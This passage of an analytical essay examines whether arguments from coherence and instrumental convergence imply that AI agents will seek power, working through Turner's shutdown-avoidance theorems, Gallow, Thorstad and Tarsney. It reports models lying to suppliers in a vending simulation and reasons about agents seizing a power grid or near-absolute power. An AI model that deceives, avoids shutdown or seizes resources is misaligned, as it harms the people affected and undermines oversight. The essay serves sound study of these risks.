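An agent can also want more of a resource only up to a limit. Suppose the robot needs 40 units of charge to finish its shift and has 30. Until it reaches 40, it has a reason to avoid cycles of trades that lose charge and to take sure gains, so the theorems apply to small trades in that range. But it has no reason to collect a 41st unit. Consistent prices only require the agent to care about the resource over the range in which it trades, whereas the inference to power-seeking requires it to keep wanting more however much it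 has.

The best reply is that the premise is empirical and may hold for some systems but not others, depending on how they are trained. Wentworth's defence, that developers will train for efficiency, makes the first two steps more plausible, but it mostly describes the agent with the heat pump. A developer who trained an agent on its final bank balance, the measure Andon Labs uses to score models in its vending benchmark, would be rewarding acquisition directly.

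Training can also give an agent a preference for a resource by accident. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about advanced AI because the system was so simple, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes less likely. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would hoard keys, it answered no and called the strategy inefficient.

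However, what a model says about a strategy doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Much newer models lied to suppliers in the vending simulation, where only their bank balance counted. The experiment with keys shows that an agent can learn to want a means to its task more than the task itself, though it doesn't show that a language model would hoard money.

In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, keith_wynroe put the general objection well. Maximizers look frightening if we consider only utility functions over the resources that people think in terms of, but we would still need an argument that building a superintelligence means picking a utility function from that set.

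### Why many goals favour keeping options open

An agent may seek resources even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. Some things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that such arguments need an account of what promoting a goal means. For instance, if an agent fetching milk already has enough money, more money may not make it likelier to get the milk.

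*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the idea into theorems. The agent's reward at each step depends on its state. In a small example, the agent starts at a junction and can go left, go right or shut down for good. There are four states where it can then stay forever: the shutdown state, one on the left and two on the right.

Suppose these four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, every other state has a reward of 0, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. It shuts down only if the shutdown state has the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or three-quarters, it avoids shutdown.

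Turner and colleagues proved that, in this example, at least half of the ways of reassigning any given set of rewards among the states favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The share grows with the number of places the agent can reach by surviving. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would make dying immediately the best choice.

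Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state s by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there, including R(s). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The two states on the right where the agent can stay each have a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two random rewards.

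The tendency to keep options open depends on what the agent's preferences are about. For example, an agent might press a red or a green button on each of three days while watching a screen. If it presses red on the first day, the screen goes blank permanently, but if it presses green, each later press changes the picture. For an agent that cares only about what it sees, there is one possible history after red and four after green. If we score these five histories at random, the blank screen scores highest a fifth of the time, so the agent presses green first in four cases out of five.

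Now suppose the agent also cares about which buttons it presses. Each first move then leads to four possible histories, because the agent can keep pressing buttons even when the screen is blank. For every scoring that favours green, swapping the scores gives one that favours red, so the tendency to keep the screen on disappears.

This is the triviality problem in another form. We must know that an agent cares about results rather than the whole history before we can treat its consistency as evidence that it will keep its options open.

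### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad doubts that it does. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with 97 harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among them but never leave. It now has 100 states it can stay in, and the best one is a sheep-counting state in 97% of the possible orders of rewards. By the same method of counting, we should expect most agents to choose to count sheep. We could reply that a clever agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, but then we would be dropping the assumption that every assignment of rewards is equally likely, which we used to conclude that agents avoid shutdown.

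Thorstad also points out that people don't get their values at random. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but he wasn't equally likely to end up with those. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How often training fails to produce the intended values is an empirical question that the theorems can't settle.

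Like Turner and colleagues, Gallow assumes almost nothing about an agent's goals, but finds no bias towards resources. Gallow gives each possible world a random score for how much the agent desires it, drawn independently of the other scores. In any single choice between two actions with different expected results, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either.

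The results differ partly because Gallow lets the agent care about its actions as well as their outcomes. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into computers. This is similar to letting the agent with the screen care about which buttons it presses.

Some biases do appear when the agent has more than two options or has to make a series of choices. Suppose an agent with random desires sees one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a 20% chance of being its favourite, so the agent is 80% likely to wait. Gallow concludes that such agents favour actions that allow more choices later.

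But this isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 5-in-6 chance of living to face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because it leads to more possible choices.

Gallow also finds a bias towards actions with more predictable results and, in many simple cases, towards keeping one's present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Gallow writes that people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

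### When power is worth having

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing roughly fit this description, insofar as they help with any goal.

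Most real choices aren't so clear, because an action usually closes off some possibilities as it opens others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome and leave the other two equally likely. In the other, it can give any outcome a 60% chance and leave the others at 20% each. If the outcomes it likes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, its expected utilities are:

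| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two of the three outcomes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Likes only one outcome | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that would accept most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few it wouldn't accept, while an agent that would accept only a few wants the power to bring one of them about. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

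Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would get nearly the best result whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects such power to tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless getting it is very costly or their prospects are already very good. If no AI system can get anywhere near that position, we can learn much less from the theorems.

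One agent's power also needn't reduce anyone else's. In one of Tarsney's examples, a group is ordering pizza, and everyone is so deferential that they would accept whatever anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

These results don't support the earlier steps of the argument. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and doubts that optimization, by penalizing sure losses, removes every other kind of agent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that AI risk scenarios usually assume a unitary optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no such goal. But an agent with many goals can still want power. A committee that has signed all its useful contracts acts like a single maximizer, and if its members all need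 electricity, it has several reasons to want more of it.

An agent can also want some power without wanting a catastrophic amount. Thorstad is glad to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The last step of the argument requires an agent that cares so little about people that it is willing to disempower them to get what it wants. Consistency neither requires nor rules this out, since a consistent agent could be willing to harm someone for nothing, or unwilling to do it for anything it will ever be offered.

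### How much of the world does the agent care about?

An agent could trade only over the temperature of one room. Each night it values 20°C at $3 more than 18°C, and 22°C at $1 more than 20°C. It will buy or sell these changes at those prices, including a direct move from 18°C to 22°C for $4. Nobody can money-pump it, and it takes every sure gain. If it can choose any temperature in between, its efficient choices have supporting weights. If it is unsure about the weather, its prices for bets on the temperature can fit a single set of probabilities. It can satisfy every theorem about consistent prices and still be indifferent to what happens in any other room.

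Suppose this agent wants money only for heating, up to the amount it needs to keep the room at 22°C for as long as it runs. If it wanted unlimited money, its goal would be much broader, because it could gain from anything in the world that pays.

Even a goal this narrow can have wide effects. A power cut might let the room fall to 18°C, and the agent could reduce that risk by taking control of the electricity grid. The agent's prices limit how much it would pay to do this. A year at 22°C instead of 18°C is worth 365 × $4 = $1,460, so if taking over the grid removed a 0.1% chance of spending the whole year at 18°C, the agent would pay at most $1.46 for it.

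The agent would pay $1, though, because it gives no weight to harm to others. A narrow goal limits what an agent will give up for power, but a very capable agent might not have to give up much. So the most worrying case for agents with modest goals, too, is one where they can gain near-absolute power by giving up little.

It is unclear whether current AI systems have broad goals. Language models readily rank outcomes such as less global poverty, but in Zhou and Ackerman's tests the rankings did not affect how hard the models worked, so the rankings may be only opinions rather than goals.

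### How far ahead does the agent look?

An agent can care about the whole world today and not at all about next month. A dollar today and a dollar next week are in effect two goods with an exchange rate between them. As with currencies, if no cycle of exchanges loses money, each date's dollar has a definite value today. If a dollar is always worth 90 cents one day earlier, a dollar in two days must be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 cents now. In general, a dollar in t days is worth

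δ^t

where δ is the daily discount factor, here 0.9.

Some agents become more impatient as a date approaches. Suppose an agent always values a dollar in t days at 1/(1 + t) dollars now, and it is due to receive $10 on day 10. On day 0, that $10 is worth 10/11, or about 91 cents, to the agent, while $15 on day 11 is worth 15/12, or $1.25, so it will pay 30 cents to swap the first payment for the second.

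When day 10 comes, $15 tomorrow is worth only $7.50 to the agent, so it will pay $2 to swap back and receive $10 that day. It then has its original payment but is $2.30 poorer. A trader who knows the agent's rule can plan both swaps from the start. An agent that sees the reversal coming can refuse the first swap or bind itself to keep the later payment. If its exchange rate changed because of unexpected news, such as a bill, the trader couldn't have planned on a profit.

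The agent avoids such reversals only if its exchange rate between two dates doesn't change predictably as they approach. If the agent also treats every day alike, it must use a constant discount factor, but any value of that factor is equally consistent. At 0.5 a day, a benefit 30 days away counts for about one billionth as much as the same benefit today, so the agent wouldn't pay $1 now to receive $1 billion then. At 0.999 a day, the delayed benefit counts for 97% as much.

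A patient lender could still get rich from an impatient agent by paying it a little now for a lot later. The impatient agent would accept each deal willingly and wouldn't return to where it started, so this isn't a money pump. But if AI systems kept their own earnings, the patient ones would probably come to own most of the wealth, so selection may favour long horizons even though consistency doesn't.

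Turner's results also depend on the agent's time horizon. When γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead. If each reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to go left as right, even though the right-hand side offers more later. The most widely applicable theorems concern agents that care only about long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it. A short horizon doesn't make an agent safe, because the agent may be able to gain something by force within that time.

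Wentworth argues that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as though it were maximizing a utility function over things far away. He compares this to electric fields. If we can put charges wherever we like, we can create any field, but in empty space only certain fields are possible. Similarly, we can explain any behaviour with goals about things close to the agent, but only some behaviour makes sense as an attempt to steer something distant.

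This is a good argument about systems that steer the distant future, and the toy theorem supports it in a simple case. The argument doesn't establish whether AI systems will do this. Wentworth says he uses utility maximization mainly because it makes problems easy to illustrate, and that the problems usually remain without it.

Anyone who claims that advanced AI will seek power by default therefore has to show that training produces goals that are broad and distant enough. The fact that a system wastes nothing doesn't show this. Developers sometimes supply part of it by giving the system a distant goal. For example, an agent that really tries to maximize its bank balance at the end of a year has a goal a year away, though it may not care what happens the day after.

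Someone who wants to release such an agent, by contrast, needs evidence that it is short-sighted. The theorems allow an agent to be short-sighted, but that is no evidence that this one is. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A developer could start by measuring the agent's time horizon directly, offering it benefits at later and later dates in exchange for a small amount of some resource now, and recording when it stops accepting.
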